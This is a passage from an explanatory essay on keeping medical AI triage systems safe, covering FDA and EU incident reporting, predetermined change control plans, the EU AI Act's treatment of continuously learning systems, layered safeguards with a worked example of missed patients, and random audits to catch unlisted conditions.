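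For medical devices, the law already requires part of the loop. In the United States, a manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the FDA that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to contribute to one if it happened again. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation (2017) allows 15 days to report most serious incidents and 10 to report a death. It also requires manufacturers to collect data actively throughout a device's life, and to report a significant rise in less serious incidents if the rise could change the balance of benefits and risks. This last duty resembles an assumption monitor, because the rise must be reported even if no single incident is serious.

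Changing an approved device can require a new review, which would delay the outer loop. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with their original application. According to its guidance of December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Similarly, the EU's AI Act (2024) says that changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial modifications if the provider planned them and they were part of the first assessment.

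Both approaches work well for changes that somebody can describe beforehand, such as monthly retraining on new X-rays from the same hospitals. A plan has to list changes in advance, and "add whatever disease appears next" would probably be too vague to include, because nobody could specify the test that the new version has to pass. Regulators can respond to surprises in other ways. In April 2020, the FDA temporarily allowed manufacturers to make some changes to imaging devices without the usual application, so that they could respond to COVID-19.

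### Moving the problem to another component

One could object that none of these requirements solves the original problem, because each seems to replace one incomplete list with another. The detector is also a learned function with blind spots, doctors make mistakes, the guard misses whatever it doesn't measure, and somebody has to choose what to monitor.

Several imperfect components can together prevent most of the harm, although the objection is right that none of them removes the uncertainty. Suppose 60 novel patients who cannot safely wait are marked routine. A weak detector flags 14 per cent of them, which leaves 52. The vital signs rule catches half of those, leaving 26, and regular checks by a nurse catch half of the remainder, leaving 13. These figures assume the three protections fail independently. If they tend to fail on the same patients, more than 13 get through.

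It also matters which component the problem moves to. Nobody can fully specify the task of recognising every dangerous disease from an X-ray, but engineers can specify a check for a pulse above 130 in one line and test it completely. Poddey and colleagues recommend two barriers for a similar reason: evidence that the assumptions are true, and constraints that the system enforces even if some assumptions are false.

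But extra components also create hazards. Each false alarm takes a doctor away from another patient, and staff may become less careful because they trust the detector. A hospital should judge the whole system by what happens to patients, and remove a detector that increases the average wait for urgent patients.

The man with carbon monoxide poisoning could still get past every immediate protection. To find out how often this happens, the hospital could give a full examination, including the blood test for carbon monoxide, to 200 randomly chosen patients a year whom no check had flagged. If 0.4 per cent of all unflagged patients had an unlisted condition, the hospital would have a 55 per cent chance of finding at least one of them in a year.
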